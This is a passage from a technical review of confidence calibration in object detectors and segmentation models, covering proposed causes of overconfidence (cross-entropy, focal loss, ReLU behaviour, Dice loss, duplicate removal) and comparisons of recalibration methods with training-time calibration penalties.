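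Checking every image produced more false finds than checking five, as expected with up to 1,000 images to search. But the errors were not independent. If every image had the same independent chance of a false find, a 92.5% success rate on five images would mean a chance of about 1.5% per image. At that rate, a search of 500 images would almost never reject an absent object, but the full search rejected 67.6%. SAM 3's false finds must therefore be concentrated in certain phrases or images, and a few confusing requests probably caused most of them.

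This caution also leads to missed objects. With 70 present and 30 absent objects, the reported rates imply that the SAM 3 check would label about 52 objects absent, and about 24 of those would actually be present. Giving the language model both the captions and SAM 3's scores would reduce this to about 13 wrong answers out of 36, but it would also triple the number of absent objects reported as present. SAM 3 also found fewer present objects when the request was descriptive, such as "backpack by the couch", than when it was a short noun phrase.

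Paul and colleagues repeated the comparison on a real robot in a university building with 36 requests. Using captions for retrieval and SAM 3 for the visual check, the system found 18 of the 21 objects that were present and falsely reported finding one of the 15 that were absent. The sample is too small to give a precise error rate, but the result is consistent with the larger test, in which a visual check greatly reduced false finds.

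## Proposed causes of overconfidence and how they have been tested

Some detectors give scores that are too high even on photographs much like their training images, so unfamiliar objects and targets that are rare in use cannot fully explain overconfidence. Researchers have also blamed the loss (the quantity that training minimizes), the behaviour of networks far from their training data, the rule that turns logits into scores, and the step that decides which boxes to keep. Much of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers.

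### Cross-entropy and all-or-nothing labels

The usual loss for class scores is cross-entropy. Labels normally assign a probability of 1 to a single class, so the loss for each training example is −ln p, where p is the score of the labelled class. This loss is zero only at p = 1, which softmax reaches only with infinitely large logits.

Suppose a network gives a vehicle logits of 2 for car, 1 for truck and 0 for bus. Multiplying all three by the same number leaves the answer as "car" but changes the score and the loss:

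| Logits | Score for "car" | Loss if it is a car | Loss if it is a truck | Average loss if 1 in 10 is a truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1.41 | 0.51 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.34 |
| 6, 3, 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.35 |

If one in ten such vehicles is really a truck, the mistakes limit how far the logits should grow, and the best of the three scores is 0.87, close to the 90% that are cars. But a large network can learn to classify every training example correctly. With no mistakes left to limit the logits, increasing them always lowers the training loss. The scores are then too high on new images, where the network still makes mistakes.

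Guo and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2017. Late in the training of their 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, loss on test images rose while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The network's classifications were therefore improving while its probability estimates got worse. In other experiments, calibration error grew with the network's depth and width. It shrank with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and continued to shrink as the penalty was increased well beyond the setting that gave the best accuracy. Guo and colleagues did not claim that any of these factors caused the overconfidence.

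Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, tracked one network as it trained on CIFAR-10, an image set with ten classes. After the 150th pass through the data, the average test loss rose, and the misclassified images accounted for the whole increase. The network became more confident in its wrong answers, and its calibration error grew at the same time.

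Overfitting can produce overconfidence even without all-or-nothing labels. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examines models that estimate the shape of a scene and assign each pixel a confidence. When the researchers trained the part that outputs confidence to the optimum of its loss, it was calibrated on the training frames but overconfident on new ones.

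Training labels seem to contribute to overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) describes earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which training on each annotator's own probabilities gave better calibration than training on a single combined label per image. Soft labels helped only to a limited extent in the detector RT-DETR, as mentioned earlier.

A falling loss on new images doesn't guarantee better calibration either. Küppers sets out a known result that splits the expected cross-entropy into two parts:

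expected loss = calibration loss + refinement loss.

The refinement part is small when the scores separate the classes well. If it falls from 0.48 to 0.40 while the calibration part rises from 0.02 to 0.05, their sum still improves from 0.50 to 0.45. *Sample Margin-Aware Recalibration of Temperature Scaling* (2025) reports that adjusting a classifier's scores with a small network lowered the cross-entropy but made calibration worse.

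### Differences between families of networks

The evidence that extra capacity causes overconfidence is mixed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* compared 180 classifiers from 16 families. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated within most families, but size did not explain the differences between families. The amount of pretraining data also mattered little. After a correction for any overall tendency to score too high or too low, one network had a calibration error of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million. The two best-calibrated families did not use convolutions (filters that slide across the image), so the researchers suggested that architecture plays a major part.

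Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that three newer classifiers, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on ImageNet. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer. ConvNeXt uses convolutions but EVA and BEiT are transformers, so convolutions don't explain the underconfidence. The newer models also had different pretraining and stronger measures against overfitting, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of architecture. On four medical image datasets, convolutional networks were consistently better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

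These findings show that high accuracy and large size aren't enough to make a model overconfident. They are consistent with the argument about cross-entropy, which predicts overconfidence only when training drives the logits too high. This may happen less in detectors than in small-image classifiers, because missing and ambiguous labels make it hard to fit every training example perfectly.

### How focal loss can produce underconfidence

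RetinaNet and many later detectors replace cross-entropy with focal loss, which multiplies it by a factor that shrinks as the score of the labelled class rises:

focal loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p.

With γ = 0, focal loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, an example whose labelled class scores 0.9 keeps 1% of its cross-entropy loss, so hard examples dominate training. This helps when nearly all candidates are easy background, but it changes which score minimizes the expected loss.

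Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020), in *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, proved that minimising focal loss still ranks the classes correctly but does not generally give their true probabilities. With two classes, the more likely class always gets too low a score, except when the probabilities are equal or one class is certain. Their formula gives these values for γ = 2:

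| True probability | Best score under cross-entropy | Best score under focal loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.81 |

With focal loss, a detector that classifies each box as car or not car should give a score of 0.69 to a box with a 90% chance of being a car, and 0.31 to a box with a 10% chance. The first score is too low and the second is too high, because focal loss moves scores towards 0.5 from both sides. It therefore causes underconfidence only for boxes that are more likely than not to be cars. RetinaNet's version also weights objects and background differently, so its scores may not match those in the table.

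Mukhoti and colleagues nevertheless found that classifiers trained with focal loss were better calibrated than those trained with cross-entropy. Charoenphakdee and colleagues explain this as two errors cancelling out, because overfitting raises the scores and focal loss lowers them. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 support this, since networks that overfit more needed a larger γ, which lowers the scores further. The best γ was 0 for an 8-layer network, 1 for a 20-layer one and 2 for a 110-layer one, and it rose to 3 when the 110-layer network had only a tenth of the training data. On most of 30 other datasets, focal loss was worse than cross-entropy.

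### Distance from the training data

Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying almost any input to such a network by a large enough number brings the softmax score of some class as close to 1 as desired.

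The proof has three steps:

1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logit of class k is a linear formula, v_k · x + a_k.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α. The input moves along a straight line, and the regions are convex, so the line can't leave a region and come back to it. Since there are finitely many regions, it eventually stays in one.
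3. In that last region the logit of class k is α(v_k · x) + a_k. The class with the largest v_k · x pulls ahead of every other class by a margin that grows with α, and its softmax score approaches 1.

The theorem requires that no two classes have the same v_k within a region, and such a tie is very unlikely in a trained network. For example, if there are two classes and the margin between their logits is 0.2α − 1, the leading class scores 0.73 at α = 10, 0.993 at α = 30 and 0.9999 at α = 50. Halving all the logits only delays this rise, so that the score reaches 0.993 at α = 55 instead of α = 30.

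Real images can't move that far, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. To test whether the effect also occurs in valid images, they scaled up random noise until each classifier gave a score of 99.9%, then forced the pixel values back into the allowed range. For all four classifiers, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still scored above 95%.

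These are valid images, but they look nothing like photographs. The CIFAR-10 classifier typically needed α = 8.1. At that scale, every original value above 0.12 ends up at the maximum. In uniform noise, that is about 88% of the values, so the image is mostly white with scattered darker specks.

A more relevant test used ordinary pictures of other things. Hein and colleagues measured the average top score of the CIFAR-10 classifier, then trained another copy to give all ten classes equal scores on noise images and on the most misleading variations of them:

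| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (known classes) | 0.949 | 0.948 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 (other classes) | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| ImageNet, without similar classes | 0.757 | 0.744 |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |

The extra training solved the problem on noise, lowering the top score to 0.100, the minimum possible with ten classes. It also helped greatly with house numbers. But it barely changed the scores for the other three collections, which most resemble the unknown objects a detector meets, so high confidence on such photographs must have another cause.

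An input's resemblance to the known classes is a likely cause of overconfidence. A classifier trained on handwritten digits had an average top score of 0.82 on handwritten letters but only 0.46 on noise. Letters are more like digits than noise is, so confidence was higher on inputs closer to the training data.

The theorem also depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, which compare an input with stored examples, give nearly equal scores to all classes far from the data. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) notes that guarantees of low confidence on unfamiliar inputs exist for neural networks, but only under specific assumptions. The proof doesn't cover transformers such as DETR, whose attention steps are not piecewise linear. If a detector has a background class, that class may receive the highest score,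 producing a confident "nothing there" rather than a false alarm.

### A forced choice between classes

Softmax scores add up to 1, so if the only options are car, person and bicycle, an elephant's top score can't be below 1/3. It can be far higher, because softmax responds only to the differences between logits. Suppose the logits are −3 for car, −6 for person and −7 for bicycle, so that none of the classes fits well:

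| Scoring rule | Car | Person | Bicycle | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax over three classes | 0.936 | 0.047 | 0.017 | no such option |
| Softmax with a background logit of 0 | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.950 |
| Independent sigmoids | 0.047 | 0.002 | 0.001 | no such option |

Logits of 10, 7 and 6 would produce the same first row, even though the match would seem much better. Being forced to choose a known class is a problem for semantic segmentation, but much less so for detectors, which can reject every known class.

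A detector that can reject every class may still give an unknown object a high score. If the elephant had a car logit of 3, the sigmoid would give 0.95. YOLOv10 uses independent sigmoids, yet it made many false detections in He and colleagues' images of unknown objects. Confident errors on unknown objects can therefore occur without a forced choice. To measure how much a forced choice adds to these errors, researchers would have to train the same network with each scoring rule and count its errors on the same images.

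Detectors with a background class often reject unknown objects. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* tested Faster R-CNN and DETR on photographs containing none of COCO's 80 classes and found that they predicted background with high probability. This result is compatible with the false alarms in other tests, since DETR makes 100 predictions per image and a few confident errors would hardly show in the plots. The study also warns that if a car's detector labels a flock of sheep as background, its output looks the same as for an empty road.

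Because the scores sum to 1, overconfidence in objects makes the background scores too low. The researchers found this pattern in a DETR after retraining its last layers to recognise giraffes and elephants. They then retrained it 100 times with background weights above the usual 0.1. Calibration generally improved as the weight rose, and mAP increased slightly.

This supports the idea that the low background weight inflates object scores, but it doesn't fully fit Park and colleagues' formula. The formula gives calibrated scores at a weight of 1, whereas the best-calibrated of the 100 detectors had a weight of 8.6. At that weight, a prediction with even odds should score only 0.10. Either something else was also raising the scores, or retraining only the last layers didn't reach the optimum that the formula describes. The value of 8.6 is also unreliable because it comes from choosing the best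 of 100 detectors.

### Dice loss

Many medical segmentation models train with Dice loss, which is 1 minus a version of the Dice score that uses pixel scores in place of a yes-or-no mask:

Dice = 2 × Σ (score × label) / (Σ score + Σ label).

It is popular because a large background can't dominate it. However, it rewards extreme scores even for pixels whose true class is uncertain. To see why, consider one pixel that has a probability q of being tumour, and hold all the other scores and the true size of the tumour fixed. Let A be the expected overlap from the other pixels, and B the sum of their scores plus the tumour's size. If the pixel gets a score s, then

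expected Dice = 2 × (A + s × q) / (B + s).

The slope of this expression has the same sign as q × B − A, which doesn't depend on s. As s goes from 0 to 1, the expected Dice therefore rises throughout if q is greater than A/B and falls throughout if q is smaller, so the best score is 1 or 0 rather than q.

For example, let A = 4 and B = 10, and suppose the pixel has a 70% chance of being tumour:

| Pixel's score | Expected Dice (higher is better) | Expected cross-entropy (lower is better) |
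|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.829 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.839 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.850 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.855 | infinite |

Cross-entropy loss is lowest on average when a pixel's predicted score equals its true probability, while Dice loss is lowest when the score is 0 or 1. The best score for Dice switches from 0 to 1 when the true probability passes A/B, which is 0.4 here, so Dice loss is lowest when a pixel with a 45% chance of being tumour gets a score of 1.

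The argument is weaker if the tumour's true size is uncertain too. The expected Dice is then an average over several values of B, and the score that maximises it can lie between 0 and 1. A real network also can't set each pixel's score separately, because neighbouring pixels share most of the computation.

*Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* cites earlier work in which Dice loss produced overconfident models and cross-entropy gave better-calibrated ones. Its own experiments compared cross-entropy alone with an equal mix of cross-entropy and Dice loss. The table gives the calibration error with all score bins weighted equally, first averaged over images and then for all images pooled:

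| Scans | Mix, per image | Cross-entropy, per image | Mix, pooled | Cross-entropy, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.136 | 0.130 | 0.116 | 0.109 |
| Abdomen | 0.107 | 0.103 | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| Brain tumours | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| Kidneys | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.110 | 0.139 |

Removing Dice loss lowered the per-image error by only 3% to 6%, and the difference was statistically significant only for the heart and abdomen. For kidneys, the pooled error increased. The average Dice score fell on all four collections, by 0.003 to 0.011.

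The comparison is a weak test of Dice loss, because the mixed loss also contains cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident errors and so counteracts Dice loss's pull towards 0 and 1. Dice loss alone might have a much larger effect. But most of the error remained without Dice loss, which suggests that it causes little of the miscalibration in models that use the common mix.

### Keeping the highest score

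Duplicate removal keeps the highest-scoring box around each object, which can itself inflate the scores of the boxes that remain. For example, if ten boxes each have a 60% chance of being correct, and their scores vary around 0.6 with independent, bell-shaped noise of standard deviation 0.1, the scores are right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 0.75. With two boxes, the highest would average about 0.66, and with a hundred, about 0.85.

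The boxes around one object cover nearly the same pixels, so their errors are probably similar. If all ten boxes share four-fifths of the variance in the noise, the expected maximum is only 0.67. If the scores differ only because some boxes are more likely to be correct, the highest score belongs to the best box and is not inflated.

Duplicate removal can also cause overconfidence without any noise. A detector might draw eight good boxes around a pedestrian and one "person" box on each of two shadows, all scored 0.8. If every good box counts as correct, 8 out of 10 are right and the scores are calibrated. Duplicate removal then discards seven of the correct boxes and neither of the false alarms. The three remaining boxes still score 0.8, but only one of them is right.

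*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* compared Faster R-CNN's output before and after post-processing, which discards low-scoring and duplicate boxes. For giraffes and elephants, the scores were too low before post-processing and too high after it. The calibration error over all classes, including background, rose from 0.077 to 0.140 for these two animals, from 0.030 to 0.085 for a set of ten traffic classes, and from 0.011 to 0.036 for all 80 COCO classes.

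Both arguments about duplicate removal predict this change in direction, but the researchers also changed the matching rule. Before post-processing, several boxes could match the same giraffe and all count as correct. Afterwards, only the box with the greatest overlap could count as correct, so any remaining duplicate became an error. The new rule alone would make the scores look less justified. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. When the researchers counted only the top class of each prediction, the error for giraffes and elephants fell from 0.080 to 0.061 after post-processing.

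DETR has no duplicate-removal step, but its scores for giraffes and elephants were also too high. Selection among boxes therefore can't be the only cause of overconfidence in detectors.

A cleaner experiment on Faster R-CNN would use the same matching rule before and after duplicate removal, and weight each raw box by one divided by the number of boxes in its cluster. In the example with the shadows, the eight boxes on the pedestrian would together count as one, so the share correct would be a third both before and after removal. Any overconfidence that appeared only after removal would then come from picking the highest score in each cluster.

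## Trials of recalibration

Recalibration corrects a detector's confidence scores without requiring engineers to know why they are wrong. It leaves the trained network unchanged and uses held-out labelled images to fit a function that converts each original score into a new one. The main alternative is to train the network with an extra penalty for miscalibrated scores. In direct comparisons on detectors, recalibration has mostly done better, provided the held-out images resemble those the detector processes in use.

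### Three ways to change a score

Temperature scaling divides the logit z by a single number T, chosen to minimise cross-entropy on the held-out images. For a detector with sigmoid scores,

new score = σ(z / T), where σ is the sigmoid function.

Platt scaling has two adjustable numbers, a scale and a shift:

new score = σ(a × z + b).

Isotonic regression assumes no particular curve. As *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (2026) sets out, it finds the function g that minimises

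Σ (y_i − g(s_i))², provided that g never decreases,

where s_i is the old score of detection i, and y_i is 1 if the detection is correct and 0 if not. The result is a staircase. Suppose the held-out images contain ten detections at each of four scores, and 3 are correct at 0.4, 5 at 0.7, 4 at 0.8 and 6 at 0.9. The share correct falls between 0.7 and 0.8, so isotonic regression merges those two groups and gives both a new score of 0.45. The other groups keep their own shares.

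With invented settings for the other two methods, two of the scores change as follows:

| Method | Old score 0.9 | Old score 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Platt scaling, a = 0.5, b = −0.6 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.60 | 0.30 |

A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, so temperature scaling raises the lower score even though only 3 in 10 of the detections with that score are correct. It therefore can't correct a detector whose scores are too high throughout the range. Platt scaling can correct such a detector because its shift, b, can lower every score.

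Isotonic regression can fit any rising relation between score and correctness. *An analysis of binary isotonic regression* (2026) proves that, when each prediction is either right or wrong, its calibration error vanishes as the held-out set grows. No such guarantee is possible for Platt scaling. But isotonic regression can overfit a small held-out set, and its steps give the same score to detections that previously ranked differently. It can also create new confident errors, because if the highest-scoring held-out predictions all happen to be correct, every later prediction in that range gets a score of exactly 1. *Beyond ECE* (2026) tested decision-tree classifiers on 15 datasets and found a risky concentration of high scores on wrong predictions in 6 datasets before recalibration, 11 after isotonic regression and 3 after Platt scaling.

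### Penalties during training

Training-time methods usually add a term to the loss:

total loss = detection loss + λ × calibration loss,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. In a method called TCD, the added term penalises the gap between a box's score and its IoU, and also constrains the class scores.

Munir, Khan and colleagues, in *Bridging Precision and Confidence*, introduced a method called BPC. It sorts the detections in each training batch by whether they are correct and whether they score above a threshold. The penalty is

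ln(1 + (correct with low scores + wrong with high scores) / (correct with high scores + wrong with low scores)).

If 30 of 100 detections are on the wrong side of the threshold, the penalty is ln(1 + 30/70) = 0.36. With 15, it is 0.16.

Training needs a quantity that changes smoothly, so BPC replaces the counts with weights that depend on the score, s. In the printed formula, a wrong detection above the threshold adds (1 − s) × tanh(s) to the numerator, or 0.21 at a score of 0.6 and 0.07 at 0.9. Raising the score of a confidently wrong detection therefore lowers the penalty, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The software may use a different formula, and BPC did improve calibration in trials.

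*Cal-DETR* (Munir, Khan and colleagues, 2023) changes the scores as well as the loss. A DETR-type detector refines its predictions over several layers, and Cal-DETR treats disagreement between the layers as a sign of uncertainty. It multiplies each final logit by 1 − tanh(variance across layers). A logit of 2.2 (score 0.90) with a variance of 0.5 shrinks to 1.18 (score 0.77). Cal-DETR also blends each object's logits with the average over all objects in the image, softens the labels to match, and adds the loss on these blends to the training loss with weight λ = 0.5. On COCO, the logit change alone lowered D-ECE from 12.8% to 11.0%, the blending alone lowered it to 9.5%, and both together lowered it to 8.4%.

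### The comparison on Deformable DETR

In the trials of both BPC and Cal-DETR, temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the D-ECE of Deformable DETR on COCO from 12.8% to 14.2%. But Munir and colleagues had fitted the temperature on Objects365, a different collection of photographs, arguing that held-out images from the same collection as the test set are often unavailable.

Kuzucu and colleagues tested how much this mattered. Isotonic regression fitted on Objects365 also gave a D-ECE of 14.2%. Fitted on COCO photographs, it gave 1.3%. They then compared several methods on COCO photographs that none of them had used, counting detections scored above 0.30:

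| Method | D-ECE | LaECE | AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 12.8 | 13.2 | 44.1 |
| TCD | 12.4 | 13.1 | 44.0 |
| BPC | 9.8 | 13.1 | 43.6 |
| Cal-DETR | 8.7 | 12.9 | 44.4 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for D-ECE | 0.9 | 16.3 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for D-ECE | 1.3 | 15.7 | 44.1 |
| Platt scaling, fitted for LaECE | 11.0 | 11.5 | 44.1 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted for LaECE | 10.2 | 8.9 | 43.7 |

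Kuzucu and colleagues found that recalibration gave the lowest error on each measure only when they fitted it for that measure. For D-ECE, they gave each held-out box a target of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. To make the scores also reflect how closely each box matched the object, they used IoU as the target.

The recalibration methods used about 2,500 labelled COCO photographs that the training-time methods did not. This gave them an advantage, but 2,500 is small compared with COCO's 118,000 training photographs, and choosing an operating threshold requires such images anyway.

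Temperature scaling did not work well even when fitted on suitable photographs. The untreated detector had an error of 12.7% on LaECE₀, the version that compares scores directly with IoU. A single temperature reduced this to 12.3% when fitted on Objects365 and 12.5% when fitted on COCO. Leaving out low-scoring detections and fitting a separate temperature for each class lowered the error to 10.6%. Platt scaling, which also adds the shift, lowered it to 9.6%, and isotonic regression lowered it to 7.7%.

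Park and colleagues found that DETR-type detectors give a calibrated score to one prediction per object and push the scores of the others towards zero, even when their boxes fit well. These low-scoring predictions are so numerous that a recalibration function fitted on every prediction would mostly fit them.

Kuzucu and colleagues also used isotonic regression to recalibrate all 14 detectors in their larger comparison. LaECE₀ ranged from 10.6% to 34.4% before recalibration and from 6.7% to 8.9% afterward. A simple function could therefore remove most of the differences in calibration between these detectors.

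### When the images change

A recalibration function describes how scores relate to correctness on the images used to fit it. Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR on altered and unfamiliar images without refitting anything. COCO-C consists of artificially degraded COCO photographs, Obj45K of photographs from Objects365, and Foggy Cityscapes of street scenes with simulated fog. The table gives LaECE₀ in per cent:

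| Method | COCO | COCO-C | Obj45K | Cityscapes | Foggy Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 12.7 | 14.6 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| Cal-DETR | 11.6 | 13.8 | 18.8 | 21.3 | 20.0 |
| Platt scaling | 9.6 | 12.8 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 11.3 |
| Isotonic regression | 7.7 | 10.7 | 17.2 | 9.0 | 10.0 |

Recalibration still helped with degraded images and fog. On Obj45K, the only natural shift of the three, it made the error slightly worse, although isotonic regression reduced the average gap between each box's score and its IoU from 35.8% to 33.3%. Cal-DETR did worse than recalibration on every set, which is evidence against the idea that calibration learned in training carries over better to new conditions.

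The obvious remedy is to refit the recalibration function on labelled images from the new setting. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of detectors under distribution shift, notes that recalibration is difficult without such labels.

### Newer trials and a reply

Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026), in *Query2Uncertainty*, repeated the comparison for detectors that place three-dimensional boxes around road users. One detector used cameras and the other used LiDAR, which measures distance with laser light. The table gives D-ECE in per cent, averaged over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60. The last two columns are for data with artificial snow, darkness and other corruptions:

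| Method | Camera | LiDAR | Camera, corrupted | LiDAR, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 8.6 | 15.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DETR | 9.3 | 15.5 | – | – |
| TCD | 9.6 | 18.2 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression, all classes together | 7.5 | 9.9 | 12.0 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression, class by class | 3.0 | 1.9 | 7.4 | 7.1 |

Neither training-time method helped. The test was hard for them because they were designed for two-dimensional boxes. TCD relies on IoU, which drops much faster in three dimensions when a box is slightly misplaced. Calibrating each class separately helped a lot, probably because the driving data mixes very common objects with rare ones. A single function fits the common classes and leaves the rare ones miscalibrated.

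Zhang and Su, who work on training-time penalties, accept Kuzucu and colleagues' result but argue that such penalties are still worthwhile where they correct problems that recalibration can't. Their example is IoU's bias against tiny objects, which they say damages the network during training, before anyone can adjust its scores.

Their own figures only weakly support this. In their drone images, the average gap between score and IoU was 0.050 without a penalty and 0.055 with the IoU-based one. Temperature scaling then lowered the second figure to 0.049, and isotonic regression lowered it to 0.047. These differences are about as large as the variation between training runs, but they show no sign of damage that recalibration couldn't undo. Recalibration can also use another definition of correctness, since the person fitting it chooses the targets. Zhang and Su found that adding isotonic regression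 to their own penalty lowered the error further, so the two can be used together. *Calibration in One Go* (2026) combines them differently, by building the recalibration step into the training of image classifiers.

### One temperature for a whole image

Recalibration in segmentation usually treats each pixel as a separate prediction and applies one function to all of them. This works badly if different parts of the image need different corrections. Suppose a two-class model gives a score of 0.95 to pixels in three regions, and is correct for 99% of them in the background, 95% inside objects and 75% along object edges. Correcting these scores would require temperatures of 0.64, 1 and 2.68 respectively. Any single temperature leaves at least two of the three regions wrong, and the one that works best for the average pixel will suit the background, which has the most pixels.

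Kirscher and colleagues tested recalibration on brain tumour scans. They fitted each method on 50 images and applied it to the combined output of five networks. Scaling all scores by a single temperature cut the ordinary calibration error from 0.340 to 0.007 but raised the error with all score bins weighted equally from 0.096 to 0.167. It improved calibration on the easy background and worsened it for the rarer, uncertain scores. Local temperature scaling, in which a small network predicts a temperature for each pixel, did no better on these scans, with an equal-weight error of at least 0.216, but it worked very well on aerial photographs of roads.

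Matrix scaling replaces the list of logits **z** with W**z** + **b**, so each class's new logit can depend on all the old ones, and the predicted label can change. If a pixel has logits of 2.0 for tumour and 1.8 for healthy tissue, adding 0.5 to every "healthy" logit changes its label from tumour to healthy. Temperature scaling can't change the label, because it keeps the logits in the same order.

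| Method | Street scenes: Dice | Street scenes: equal-weight error | Brain tumours: Dice | Brain tumours: equal-weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 79.4 | 0.122 | 76.9 | 0.096 |
| One temperature | 79.4 | 0.039 | 76.9 | 0.167 |
| Matrix scaling | 73.4 | 0.072 | 68.4 | 0.069 |
| Order-preserving scaling | 79.4 | 0.041 | 76.9 | 0.055 |

Matrix scaling changed only 0.1% of the labels in the brain scans, but the Dice score fell by 8.5 points because tumours take up so little of a scan. About 75% of the changes turned a correct label into a wrong one, and 19% did the reverse. Kirscher and colleagues point to two causes: the networks were trained on a mix of Dice loss and cross-entropy while the recalibration minimised cross-entropy alone, and the recalibration had only 50 images to fit a function with many parameters.

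The last row of the table shows their remedy, which uses a different matrix for each predicted class but constrains each matrix to keep the classes in their original order. The constraint worsened calibration only slightly or not at all on these two collections. On the road photographs, which have only two classes, the unconstrained version was better calibrated.

They also found a flaw in matrix scaling that is unrelated to labels. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (2, 0) and (5, 3) both give the leading class a probability of 0.88. If a recalibration function halves only the second logit, that probability stays at 0.88 in the first case but rises to 0.97 in the second. Converting the logits to log-probabilities beforehand removes the discrepancy. In the street scenes, this lowered the equal-weight error of matrix scaling from 0.072 to 0.040.

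### A calibration loss for medical scans

Training-time penalties have a better record in segmentation, where a single scan contains enough pixels to measure calibration during training. *Average Calibration Losses for Reliable Uncertainty in Medical Image Segmentation* added the equal-weight calibration error itself to the usual mix of Dice loss and cross-entropy. One version sorted pixel scores into 20 separate bins. A "soft" version shared each score between the two nearest bins, which gives training a smoother signal. The table shows the equal-weight error averaged over images, with the Dice score in brackets:

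| Scans | Usual loss | With temperature scaling | Separate bins | Soft bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.136 (0.871) | 0.102 (0.871) | 0.101 (0.870) | 0.073 (0.864) |
| Abdomen | 0.107 (0.883) | 0.093 (0.883) | 0.103 (0.881) | 0.087 (0.879) |
| Brain tumours | 0.146 (0.905) | 0.135 (0.905) | 0.132 (0.905) | 0.102 (0.888) |
| Kidneys | 0.171 (0.859) | 0.145 (0.859) | 0.131 (0.863) | 0.109 (0.860) |

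Soft bins gave the lowest calibration error on all four collections, but the Dice score fell significantly on three of them. Separate bins did about as well as temperature scaling overall. Raising the weight of the soft-bin penalty improved calibration further but also reduced accuracy further, so a hospital could choose its own balance between the two.

The comparison favours the new loss in two ways. First, the measure in the table is the one the loss minimises, and the ordinary calibration error did not improve significantly on the abdominal or kidney scans. Second, the only recalibration method in the trial was scaling by a single temperature, the least flexible method available. A comparison with a method like Kirscher and colleagues' order-preserving scaling would be fairer.

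The penalty also works less well when a structure is missing from the scan. More than half of the kidney test cases have no cyst, and any softening of the "cyst" scores in those cases counts as an error.

### What a function of the score cannot do

Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.9 both to a pedestrian and to a shadow that it labels "person". Any recalibration that depends only on the score gives both the same new score. If 60% of the detections scored 0.9 are correct, the calibrated score is 0.6. The shadow is then no longer a confident error, but the correct detection of the pedestrian also loses its high score.

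Squared error shows how much a correction can achieve. For a group of detections with the same old score, of which a share q is correct, the average squared difference between the new score g and the outcome is

q × (1 − g)² + (1 − q) × g² = (g − q)² + q × (1 − q).

Recalibration can remove the first term on the right but not the second. With q = 0.6, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the squared error from 0.33 to 0.24. The remaining 0.24 arises because correct and incorrect detections share a score, so no choice of g can reduce it.

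Kuzucu and colleagues found the same pattern. Isotonic regression cut UP-DETR's binned error from 34.4% to 8.2%, but the average gap between each box's score and its IoU fell only from 35.2% to 22.2%. The scores became much more accurate for groups of boxes but remained far off for many single boxes.

If g always rises with the old score, it keeps the detections in the same order. Any threshold on the new scores then keeps the same boxes as some threshold on the old scores. Such recalibration can help an engineer choose the threshold, but it can't improve the trade-off between false alarms and missed objects.

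Distinguishing the shadow from the pedestrian requires information that the score doesn't contain. Class-by-class recalibration also uses the predicted label, and other corrections use the box's size or position, but two "person" boxes of similar size in similar places would still get the same score. Beemelmanns and colleagues added a measure of how closely a detection's internal features resemble those of correct detections in training. If a shadow's features are unusual, its score can fall while the pedestrian's stays high.

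The extra information brought a modest benefit. On corrupted camera images, it lowered the D-ECE of class-by-class isotonic regression from 7.4% to 7.2%. When the correction was fitted in Boston and tested in Singapore, D-ECE fell from 5.1% to 3.6%. On ordinary driving data, mAP rose by 0.1 points for the camera detector and fell by 0.2 for the LiDAR detector, so the extra information did little to rank correct detections above wrong ones.

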